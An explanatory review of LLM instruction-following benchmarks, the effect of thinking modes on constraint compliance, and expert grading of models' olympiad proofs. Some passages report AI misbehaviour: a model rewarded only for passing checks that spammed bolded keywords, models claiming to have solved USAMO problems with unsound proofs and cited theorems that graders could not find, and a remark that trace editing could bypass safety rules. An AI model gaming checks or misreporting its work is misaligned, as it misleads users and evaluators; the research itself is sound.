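A model can also fail to follow a short, easy request that specifies exactly what the answer should look like. If a user asks for a product description that is under 100 words, mentions the price twice and contains no commas, the model may write good copy but break one of the three rules. Each such checkable requirement is called a constraint.

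Instructions become harder to follow as constraints are added. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time will meet all of ten only about 60% of the time. Exact constraints, such as "exactly six bullet points", are harder to meet than loose ones such as "keep it short". Models also learn in training to use headings and lists, so a request for plain paragraphs goes against their usual style. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) consists of instructions that conflict with such training conventions. Some constraints must hold throughout a conversation. If a user rules out nuts in the first message, a dessert suggested in the tenth should not contain them.

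Following instructions is a different skill from solving a hard problem. Most mathematics tests score only the final answer, which the model can reach by any route. A constraint usually applies to the whole answer, and the model can't go back and revise as it writes, so it has to plan the length and layout in advance. A reasoning model can draft and count in its trace, but it still has to reproduce the result in its answer. Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* that an accurate answer can break the rules and a wrong one can follow them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, became much better at mathematics while becoming worse at following instructions.

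### How IFEval scores an answer

The best-known test of instruction following is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It uses 25 types of constraint that a short program can check, so no person or model has to judge the answers. These include word counts, required or forbidden words, the number of paragraphs, capital letters, and a set closing phrase. The researchers attached one to three constraints to each writing task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then checked every prompt by hand. The final set has 541 prompts, averaging about one and a half constraints each.

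Suppose a prompt asks for a note to a neighbor in at most 60 words, all in lower case, with no commas. The model writes 52 words in lower case but uses one comma. The program counts the words, searches for capital letters and commas, and records two passes and one failure. The model scores 67% by constraint (two of three) but zero by prompt, because it did not meet every constraint. If it then meets the only constraint in a second prompt, its scores rise to 75% by constraint (three of four) and 50% by prompt (one of two).

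GPT-4, the strongest model in the original study, met 83.6% of individual constraints and met every constraint in 76.9% of prompts. Google's smaller PaLM 2 S scored 55.8% and 43.1%. If GPT-4's failures had been independent, its prompt score would have been about 76%, so breaking one constraint apparently made it little more likely to break another in the same answer.

Both of these scores are strict: the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it. If the prompt asks for a set closing phrase and the model prints it in bold, the formatting symbols can make a simple text match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose score. The program checks eight versions of each answer, made by keeping or removing the formatting symbols, the first line and the last line, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This allows a harmless opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but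 it can also pass an answer that is too long if removing a line brings it under the limit.

### Constraints that models have not practiced

By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters were scoring over 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that many developers had in effect trained for the test. The technical report for one Nvidia model, for instance, describes training prompts built from IFEval's list of constraints.

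IFBench tests whether the skill carries over to new types of constraint. It has 58 of them and 300 prompts. The tasks come from real, previously unpublished conversations with ChatGPT, and a person checked that each constraint suited its task. One constraint requires two statements for every question, another requires every standard punctuation mark, and a third requires a French word at regular intervals. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

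Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the gap between the two tests as overfitting, meaning that models had learned the 25 familiar constraints rather than the general skill. Some of the gap must have another cause, because the researchers deliberately included challenging constraints in the newer test. Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. A model trained on familiar constraints with different numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, consistently did worse than a model trained on the test's own range, so what it had learned did not fully transfer to new numbers. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

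They also used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for each constraint that a program found it had met. An 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. Their best small model reached about 54% on IFBench, ahead of most leading models of the time, and they name o3 as the exception.

Scores have since risen a great deal. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, listed Grok 4.3 first on its *IFBench Benchmark* page in November 2026 with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. These may not be the best scores today's models could achieve, because the company no longer counts IFBench towards its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. IFBench scores are not directly comparable with most published IFEval scores, because Ai2, the institute that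 released IFBench, generally reports loose scores by prompt, while developers often report strict ones for IFEval.

### Instructions that have to last through a conversation

IFEval and most of IFBench give the model all its instructions in one message. Multi-IF extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in eight languages, and *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports that the best model's score fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over those turns. A program can still check Multi-IF's constraints.

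MultiChallenge tests less mechanical requirements. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, wrote 273 conversations of up to ten turns, in which the model has to produce the last reply. The conversations fall into four groups:

- Instruction retention: the user sets a rule in the first message, such as no films rated 15 or 18, and the reply must still obey it.
- Inference memory: the user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy in passing and later asks for dessert recipes.
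- Versioned editing: the user changes a schedule several times, then asks for an edit to an earlier version.
- Self-coherence: the user wrongly sums up what the model said earlier, and the model should correct the mistake instead of agreeing.

No simple program can tell whether a recipe contains nuts, so a language model has to judge the replies. When the researchers gave a judge model the whole conversation and asked whether the reply was good, it agreed with experienced human raters only 36% of the time, probably because it was prone to the same oversights as the models it was judging. The researchers then had a person write one yes-or-no question for each conversation that the judge could answer from the final reply alone, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts. Agreement with the human raters rose to 93%.

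Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard lists scores for o3 and several other models. The top three scores come from a more recent Scale Labs summary.

| Model | MultiChallenge score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78.7% |
| Muse Spark | 75.5% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 63.2% |
| o3-pro, high effort | 62.4% |
| o3, high effort | 56.6% |
| o4-mini, high effort | 44.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% |

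GPT-6.1 Sol leads Gemini 4 Argon by about nine conversations, well within the published margins of error. The older models in the table had a slight advantage over some of their competitors. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, had failed it, so the test is biased against those six.

The choice of judge affects the scores too. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* gives GPT-5 69.6% with o3-mini as the judge, and Fast Company Middle East reports OpenAI's figure for o3 as 60.4%. The gain from o3 to GPT-5 is 9.2 points by OpenAI's figures and 6.6 by Scale's. In early 2026, Scale made Gemini 2.5 Pro the judge and revised 54 questions for ambiguity, so OpenAI's and Scale's figures may also be based on different questions. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, report that the new judge's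 rate of agreement with people is over five points higher than the old one's.

They also found that models had improved most at remembering instructions and details about the user. Returning to an earlier version of a text remained the hardest task, with an average score of about 38.5% and a best score of 57.5%. In March, they wondered whether the top models were approaching a ceiling at about 66% overall. The best score has since risen by 16 points.

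### Ten versions of the same instruction

Even a high score on these tests reflects only one wording of each request. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (December 2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues asked how often a model that passes an IFEval prompt also passes close variations of it.

A pilot experiment varied the word counts in 48 IFEval prompts that set a length. The number went from 50 to 800 in steps of ten, each time with "at least", "at most" and "around", which produced 10,944 prompts for the small model Qwen3-8B. The results jumped up and down as the number changed, most of all with "around". Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made many prompts fail. Difficulty cannot explain this, because any text that meets the 600-word limit also meets the 610-word limit. The new number evidently led the model to write a different text, which happened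 to be too long.

For the main test, IFEval++, the researchers had a language model write nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three with each of three methods.

| Version | Example | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A blog post on sleeping well, at least 400 words | At least 400 words |
| Rephrased | The same request in other words | At least 400 words |
| Distractor added | The same request, plus a rule about blank lines between paragraphs | At least 400 words |
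| Reconfigured | The same post, around 450 words | Around 450 words |

If a constraint has no number to change, such as a requirement to use JSON (a data format), the third method changes the task and keeps the constraint. The added distractor never counts towards the score and only tests whether an extra request makes the model neglect the original one.

Automatically written prompts can be faulty, and one impossible version would make a whole group of ten impossible to pass. The team therefore built a validity checker, which uses GPT-5-mini to check whether each new prompt matches the code that will score the answers. The checker caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts into which the researchers had deliberately introduced errors. It also flagged some original IFEval prompts, many of which were flawed or ambiguous, and the team corrected them. Accidental errors may be subtler than deliberate ones,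 so a few bad prompts could remain. However, GPT-5 passed every prompt in 78.4% of the groups, so at most about a fifth of the groups can contain an impossible version.

Dong and colleagues score each model with reliable@10, the share of groups in which it satisfies all ten versions. This differs from pass^k, which repeats one prompt unchanged. They tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open. The last column below shows what each model would have scored if it had failed each version independently, at the rate it failed the originals.

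| Model | Original prompts | All ten versions | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 43.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 0.4% |

GPT-5 was the most reliable model, but its score still fell by 17.5 points, or 18.3% of the original. This means that nearly one in five of the prompts it passed in their original form had at least one close variant that it failed. Qwen3-0.6B, the least reliable model, lost 61.8% of its original score.

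Every model in the table did better than it would have if its failures were independent, so the failures cluster in certain groups. If GPT-5's failures were independent, about 185 of the 541 groups would have contained at least one failed version, but only about 117 did. The related prompts are probably somewhat harder than the originals on average. If so, independent failures would leave even fewer groups fully passed, and the clustering is stronger than it looks. The clustering is clearest in Qwen3-0.6B, which fails 42% of single prompts and would almost never pass ten in a row unless it handled some kinds of constraint reliably and others hardly at all.

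The clustering is far from complete, because GPT-5 would have kept its 95.9% if it had passed or failed each group as a whole. A developer can find some of the constraints it handles poorly by testing each type, but cannot assume that other wordings of a request will work because one did. Some of the scattered failures may also come from ordinary variation between runs, since GPT-5 answered each version only once. Running the original prompt ten times would show how much of GPT-5's drop comes from this variation and how much from the new wording.

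The ranking also changes. Gemma 3 27B came 17th among the open models on the original prompts but seventh on all ten versions. Most models handled rephrasing best. Distractors and changed constraints lowered scores more, presumably because they change what the model has to write as well as what it has to interpret.

### Reasoning and other remedies

Reasoning models have become increasingly reliable on IFEval++, but reasoning is not necessary for a good result. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, was the most reliable open model. Dong and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of four models. More effort usually helped, especially with GPT-5-mini, whose traces showed it working out what the user wanted before writing, but it made Qwen3-32B's results worse.

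Pyatkin and colleagues found some evidence that reasoning helps on IFBench. They trained base models to reason before answering and compared them with versions already tuned as assistants. After the same kind of training on constraints, the reasoning versions scored 2 to 9.5 points higher in three model families. But the two groups started from different models and had different length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

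Dong and colleagues then tried three remedies with small models. The first was to predict which prompts a model would fail, so that software could reword them in advance. The models' own stated confidence predicted failure barely better than chance. A simple classifier based on the model's internal activity did better, but it was still too unreliable to depend on. Given one prompt that the model would follow and one that it would not, the classifier ranked them correctly about 76% of the time.

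The second remedy was more training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a general set of instructions slightly lowered its reliability, but fine-tuning it on new variants of the IFEval prompts steadily raised reliable@10 to over 45%. However, the researchers removed only exact copies of the test prompts from this training set, so the model was trained on the same tasks and constraints as the test. The gain may not carry over to other instructions.

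Sampling several answers and keeping one that passes the check worked best. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B overtook the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, which had one. The gains leveled off at about 12 attempts. This method is practical for word counts and required phrases because the software that calls the model can run the same check before showing the answer. It helps much less with a request such as "make it sound friendly", where no program can pick the successful attempt.

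### How the number and order of constraints matter

IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints, but the standing instructions for a business application may contain dozens. Purpura and colleagues at the bank Capital One built MOSAIC, a test with up to 20 constraints per prompt. Its 4,000 prompts ask for marketing emails, reviews, help-page entries and internal memos about eight products. The constraints come from a pool of 21, and the researchers balanced the set so that each one appears in short and long lists and in different positions. Programs check format and wording. GPT-4o-mini judges matters such as tone and unsupported claims, and it agreed with one human expert 82% of the time and with another 83%.

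The seven models had very uneven abilities. Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions to format text as lists with dashes 99% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 66% and DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter version of R1 only 7%. All seven scored close to 100% on avoiding contradictions and keeping a given tone, though a lenient judge would also produce such high scores.

Nearly all the models met a smaller share of the constraints, on average, when a prompt had more than 15. This means each constraint became less likely to be met, whereas the share of perfect answers would fall with longer lists even if each constraint were as easy as before. The drop was steepest for the R1 version and Qwen3 8B, which the researchers describe as reasoning models. Both were also small and ran in compressed form, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

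Some constraints make others harder to meet. Most models were worse at writing at a set reading level when they also had to include given keywords, probably because the keywords were often long or technical. For Qwen3, opening with a set marker and answering entirely in JSON were also negatively correlated, but this hardly mattered because the model met each rule more than 99% of the time.

The order of the constraints also affects scores, but the effect differs between models. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more often, while Mixtral, Gemini and Claude did better with later ones. List length may partly explain the first pattern, because only long lists have late positions, and models do worse on long lists anyway. That bias works against the second pattern, so the evidence for it is more convincing. Someone writing long instructions therefore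 can't rely on putting the most important point first, and would have to test the order on the model they are using.

### What the programs cannot check

A program that counts words does not check whether they make sense. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it only for passing such checks. They then asked it how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and at least six highlighted passages. The model printed the keywords in bold over and over.

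This was an extreme case, but training had more generally shifted the model towards meeting constraints at the expense of the task itself. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from before the training higher when it ignored the constraints and judged only how well they dealt with the task. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Adding a reward for overall quality raised that score to 31.6 but lost most of the improvement on IFBench, where the model ended at 30%. IFEval++ also doesn't measure answer quality, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge, so GPT-5's 78.4% is the share of groups in which it met the formal requirements, regardless of how good the blog posts were.

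The need for automatic checks also limits which instructions the tests can include. A sample IFBench item shown by the Stanford AIMS Lab is a multiple-choice question about nighttime air pollution in the countryside, and the answer must include at least ten palindromes. People are much more likely to ask for an explanation that a beginner can follow, or for a summary that leaves out anything confidential.

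Newer tests include more requests of this kind. *LIFT* (2026) has constraints on content and constraints that apply to only one part of an answer. It also describes two tests with criteria written by experts: AdvancedIF, which has 1,645 prompts with an average of 6 to 10 criteria each, and ComplexConstraints, which has 10 to 40 criteria per prompt. Small errors in judging these criteria also add up. If an answer must meet all 40 criteria to pass, a judge that correctly recognizes each success 98% of the time will fail a perfect answer more than half the time.

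## The same model with thinking on and off: effects on instruction following

Comparing a reasoning model with a general one rarely shows the effect of the reasoning itself. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model but trained them differently, so R1's lower IFEval score could come from the training, the long trace before each answer, or both. A thinking switch removes much of this uncertainty because testers can send the same model the same prompt with thinking on and then off. The model's parameters stay the same, and only a short signal in the text around the prompt changes.

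Testers can also compare the two results for each prompt. The model may pass both times, fail both times, pass only with thinking or pass only without it. If it passes 50 of 500 prompts only with thinking and another 55 only without it, its score is just one percentage point lower with thinking, although the results differ on more than a fifth of the prompts.

Comparing the same model with thinking on and off measures only the effect of thinking while the model answers. If reasoning training has already made the model worse at following instructions in both modes, the comparison will miss it. Turning thinking off also doesn't always stop the reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) found between 24 and 196 reflective expressions in Qwen3-8B's answers with thinking off on each of three mathematics and science tests. An older Qwen model without a thinking mode produced none. Short writing tasks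 probably leave less room for such reasoning.

### Small average changes, many reversals

In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran IFEval's 541 prompts on five Qwen3 models from Alibaba and four Hunyuan models from Tencent. Software removed the reasoning trace before scoring, and an answer passed only if it met every constraint in the prompt.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Passed only with thinking | Passed only without |
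|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 8.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 73.8% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 10.4% | 8.5% |

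Thinking lowered the scores of all five Qwen3 models, by 0.55 to 3.52 points. It raised the scores of three Hunyuan models and left the fourth unchanged. Results on individual prompts changed much more than the averages did, with 10% to 20% of prompts switching between pass and fail in the Qwen3 models and 19% to 24% in the Hunyuan models.

None of the Qwen3 drops is convincing alone. In the largest, for the 1.7B model, thinking turned about 45 failures into passes and about 64 passes into failures. If thinking had no overall effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in twelve. The drops are more convincing together because all five models scored lower with thinking on, but the models are closely related and answered the same prompts, so they don't count as five independent tests.

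Some of the reversals may have little to do with thinking. IFEval++ showed that rewording a prompt can turn a pass into a fail, and the signal that turns thinking on or off also changes the model's input. Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 runs with two other seeds and got nearly the same averages, but the models always chose the most probable token, so changing the seed could have almost no effect. Making an irrelevant change to the prompt while keeping the thinking setting the same would show how many reversals to expect from a change in input alone.

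### Planning improves and exact form gets worse

The reversals follow a pattern. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups after seeing how thinking affected each one in the Qwen3 models.

| Group | Examples | Qwen3, all answers | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan, range of four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Word counts, letter counts, a given first word in a given paragraph | +5.3 | +3.6 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
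| Exact form (9 types) | No commas, all lower case, a set closing phrase, repeating the prompt word for word | −8.5 | −1.8 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
| Neutral (11 types) | JSON, forbidden words, number of bullet points | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

Changes are in percentage points. "Similar length" means word counts within 20% of each other. The Qwen3 figures pool every constraint, while the Hunyuan figures average over constraint types, so their magnitudes are not directly comparable.

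Senthil Kumar put a constraint in the exact-form group (which the study calls "Precision") if thinking consistently made Qwen3 worse at it, so the Qwen3 results cannot confirm the grouping. The Hunyuan results can test it because the groups were already fixed. In all four models, thinking helped with planning and hurt exact form. This supports the split, although another researcher might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

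Thinking helps with planning because the model can use its trace to draft an outline, count the sections and decide where each required item goes. An exact rule such as "no commas" needs little planning, but a single slip anywhere in the answer breaks it.

Answer length explains much of the exact-form loss. If each word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a stray comma, a 150-word answer will avoid commas 86% of the time and a 300-word answer 74%. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models' answers were 11 to 67 words longer on average. Median length hardly changed except in the smallest model, so in the others a minority of much longer answers must account for most of the increase.

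When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers within 10%, 20% or 30% of each other in length, the exact-form loss shrank to between 1.6 and 2.3 points. These length limits may also exclude some real failures, because a model that fails to repeat the prompt, or writes one response when the user asked for two, will produce a shorter answer. Even the 30% limit excluded 42% of the pairs.

Senthil Kumar also tested four of the Qwen3 models by altering their internal activity. For each constraint whose result changed between thinking on and off, he recorded parts of the model's activity as it read the prompt in the successful run, copied them into the failed run, and had the model answer again. For 52% of the exact-form failures, but only 31% of the planning failures, at least one of these copies fixed the problem. This suggests that some exact-form failures begin before the model writes any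 reasoning, while planning gains depend more on the written reasoning. However, the comparison is uneven because the planning failures came from runs without thinking and the exact-form failures from runs with it.

### Earlier findings of harm

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) reported larger losses a year earlier in *When Thinking Fails*. They tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, whose 1,150 instructions combine constraints through sequences, choices and nested conditions. For most models, they compared an ordinary prompt with one that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. All but one model met fewer constraints on IFEval when asked to reason, and every model did worse on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B's score on IFEval fell from 75.2% to 59.0%.

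Prompting a model to reason is a less controlled test than turning on a built-in thinking mode, because the prompt also changes the instructions. It also makes general models do something they may have had little training in. Li and colleagues used the built-in thinking mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scores fell only slightly with thinking on, from 90.6% to 90.2% on IFEval and from 69.8% to 69.0% on ComplexBench.

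Li and colleagues read the answers and found that reasoning helped models produce valid JSON, use a rare letter a set number of times or write exactly 15 capitalized words. It hurt when a model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language. This largely matches Senthil Kumar's split, with some exceptions. For example, Li and colleagues found that reasoning helped models put an answer in quotation marks, while Senthil Kumar found that it hurt.

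*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studied the same problem in mathematics. Its test, MathIF, adds one to three checkable constraints to 420 problems, from school level to the AIME. Typical constraints are to keep the solution under 500 words or to avoid capital letters. Qwen3-14B, the best of 23 reasoning models, met all the constraints in 50.7% of prompts.

The constraints also made most models worse at mathematics. Qwen3-14B's share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 64.3%, and a small 1.5B model distilled from R1 fell from 52.9% to 31.7%. Part of the drop may be because mathematics is harder to write under odd rules, which people would find distracting too.

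Training experiments gave more direct evidence of a trade-off. A 7B Qwen2.5 base model met all the constraints in 16.0% of prompts. Reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered this to 10.5% while raising the model's average mathematics score from 13.6% to 28.4%. When training also included a small reward for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer, the model met all the constraints in 14.5% of prompts, but its mathematics score reached only 24.8%. Comparing the trained model with thinking on and off cannot reveal this loss, because the training changed the model in both modes.

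### Does a long trace push the instruction too far away?

Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning separates the instruction from the answer, so the model attends less to the instruction when it starts answering. They tested this in several ways.

In one experiment, software added the word "Wait" whenever a small R1-style model tried to stop thinking. The model met a steadily smaller share of the constraints as the number of additions rose from two to eight. In another experiment, the researchers gave the same model more reinforcement learning with different limits on response length.

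| Length limit during training | All constraints met | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

The overall trend fits the explanation, although the difference between the shortest and longest limits is only 20 of the 420 prompts.

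The most informative experiment repeated the constraint near the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints in 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%. The repetition made the trace longer, so length alone cannot explain the harm to instruction following. But repeating an instruction also emphasizes it, which could help however far the original instruction is from the answer. The repetition also reduced correct answers, from 70.0% to 63.8% for Qwen3-32B and from 51.9% to 30.0% for another model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B.

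Li and colleagues measured models' attention to the constraints while they wrote their answers. Reasoning usually reduced this attention, more so when it had led to a failure. Some reduction is unavoidable, because a model divides a fixed amount of attention over all the preceding text, and a reasoning trace adds to that text. The larger reduction in failed answers is better evidence that lost attention caused the failures, though not proof.

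Other results fit the distance explanation less well. Li and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and instruction following. In Senthil Kumar's study, longer traces were associated with slightly more success on exact-form constraints, the group that thinking harmed. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on conversations of four to ten turns and found that they broke early instructions no more often than recent ones. Distance may matter in long mathematical solutions, but it does not seem to be a general cause of failure.

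### Do models follow instructions about the reasoning itself?

A user may also want to control the reasoning trace, for example to keep it short or read it in their own language. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open reasoning models 300 questions, each with one rule for the trace. The rules covered language, length, JSON, capital letters, commas and a closing disclaimer. For comparison, the models also had to follow the same rules when writing out their reasoning in the visible answer.

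On average, the models followed 57.3% of the rules in the visible answer but only 15.6% in the reasoning trace. The best model, a large Qwen3, followed 78.7% in the answer and 25.0% in the trace. No model wrote its trace in JSON or entirely in capitals when asked. DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language in its trace, perhaps because DeepSeek had rewarded it in training for sticking to one language. Training rewards usually depend on the final answer, so they do little to teach models to follow other rules about the trace.

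Compliance was lower on harder sets of questions, even after the researchers controlled for reasoning length. Each model's correlation is based on only five sets, so its exact size is unreliable.

Breaking a rule in the trace might contribute to the exact-form losses, although it does not necessarily make the answer break it too. Language models tend to continue in the style of the preceding text, so a model that has just written a thousand words of ordinary English, with commas and capital letters, may be less likely to switch to lower case without commas. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

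### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy, tested by Li and colleagues, is to ask the model to review its reasoning and first answer, then revise if necessary. On IFEval, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's score with reasoning from 57.7% to 74.3%, compared with 63.6% without reasoning. Most other models improved too, but some very small ones got worse. On the more complicated ComplexBench, ten of 14 models did worse after checking. The method also requires a second response to every prompt.

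Another option is to turn thinking on only when it is likely to help. When Li and colleagues left this choice to the models, the models often reasoned unnecessarily. Training a separate classifier worked better, but each model needed its own. Even with these classifiers, ten models scored lower on IFEval than they had without reasoning, and only three scored higher. For simple formatting tasks, turning thinking off would often have worked just as well and used much less compute.

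Developers can also insert a reminder into the model's reasoning trace. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) describes starting the trace with a sentence such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." This raised the IFEval scores of four open models by 3.0 to 6.7 points without retraining. For a 32B R1-style model, the gain was 6.7 points over the ordinary prompt but only 1.9 over a prompt with a reminder added. Users can therefore get much of the benefit by restating the rule in the prompt.

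The best place for a reminder is uncertain. Thinking Intervention worked best at the start of the trace, whereas Fu and colleagues got a large improvement from a reminder near the end. The Thinking Intervention study's detailed comparison of positions used harmful requests that models should refuse, so its results may not apply to formatting. Most commercial providers don't let users edit the trace, partly because attackers could use the same access to bypass safety rules.

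Training can also help, but it may weaken other abilities. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI on reasoning traces that followed the rules. Compliance in the trace rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 73%. More training raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. Telling models that their first trace had broken the rule also helped, though no model reached 45% compliance. *ImpRIF* (2026) trains models to reason about complicated instructions and also tests them on mathematics and logic.

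A developer can also let the model solve the problem freely and format the answer afterwards. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that this recovered most of the reasoning accuracy that models lose when they must use a strict format. They found the loss mainly in open models, with little or none in most closed commercial ones.

### Does the penalty persist in leading models?

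Recent results show little sign that thinking generally makes commercial models worse at following instructions. Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed (2026), in *The Instruction Gap*, tested 13 model configurations on 600 business queries with rules about content, format, tone and procedure. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke rules 1,202 times with thinking off and 1,094 times with it on, a drop of 9%. With thinking on, it also made unsupported claims in fewer answers (3%, down from 8%) but declined to answer more often (15%, up from 11%). This evidence is useful but limited, because another language model counted the violations and the authors work for Yellow.ai, which sells AI services.

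In that study, Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking broke 731 rules, fewer than the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. A model can therefore do well without thinking, and differences between models can be much larger than the effect of turning thinking on or off.

ComplexIF, released in November 2026, found a much larger benefit in a newer open model. Thinking raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% on tasks with up to three constraints spread over a conversation. The constraints came from IFBench, and many require counting or coordination, which may explain why thinking helped so much more than on IFEval. The best commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of these tasks with thinking on. Xu and colleagues ran the commercial models with thinking and nearly all the open ones without it, so their main ranking exaggerates the gap between the two groups.

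More reasoning effort also improved GPT-5-mini's reliability on IFEval++, and greatly improved Gemini 4 Carbon's on the mathematical and rule-following questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The two highest IFBench scores listed by Artificial Analysis came from models running with reasoning. These results do not show whether thinking still makes models worse at meeting exact-form constraints, because a gain in planning could hide the loss.

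Thinking can have mixed effects on how commercial models handle other kinds of question. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that it improved GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points on commonsense questions. Claude gained 33 points on questions about what a speaker really means but lost 20 on those with misleading wording. The effects can also change between versions of a model. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), switching on reasoning stopped GPT-5.4 from answering data questions before looking at the data, but GPT-5.5 kept doing this at every effort level tested.

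Clean on/off tests are becoming harder to run on the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 does not let users turn thinking off. *Exstill* (2026) describes how companies now offer thinking as a range of effort levels, which start at "none" for OpenAI's models but at "low" for Claude. On models without an off setting, testers can only compare less thinking with more.

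## Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

If five points on a circle are joined in every pair by straight lines, and no three lines cross at the same point inside the circle, the lines divide it into 16 regions. A solver might reach that answer by noticing that one, two, three and four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, and guessing that the number doubles each time. Final-answer grading would give this full credit, even though the doubling rule is false. It predicts 32 regions for six points, but there are only 31.

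A sound argument counts the regions each line adds. A new line adds one region, plus one more for each earlier line it crosses inside the circle. Five points have ten lines between them and five crossings, one for each set of four points, so there are 1 + 10 + 5 = 16 regions. For six points, there are 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

Grading with an answer key doesn't distinguish between these two solvers. It also gives credit for lucky guesses, which makes pass@k hard to interpret when k is large. Someone has to check the model's argument itself to find out whether it is sound.

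### When experts grade the proofs

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks high-school students for full proofs. Each model attempted every problem four times. Two graders independently marked each solution out of seven, from a group of four who had all been on their countries' olympiad teams or competed for a place. On the first problem, for example, a solution earned one point for a formula for each digit of a number, three for rewriting that formula in a more useful form, two for a bound and one for finishing correctly.

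The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 did best, with an average of 12.6 points out of 42, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3, o3 with 9.1 and o4-mini with 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. This group included the original R1, although it had solved 75% of the AIME problems from the same year.

USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so the grading method does not explain the whole difference. But the solutions contained faults that an answer key would miss. Some dismissed essential steps as trivial, or checked a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders could not find anywhere. Every attempt included a claim to have solved the problem, except two by o3 at the second problem, which stated that it had no rigorous solution.

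Training on short answers may have caused some of the errors. The fifth problem is to find every whole number with a certain property. Alibaba's QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers have it, then gave "2" as its final answer, apparently because it treated the problem as having a single-number answer. Grading only the final answer would have given no credit for this mostly correct reasoning.

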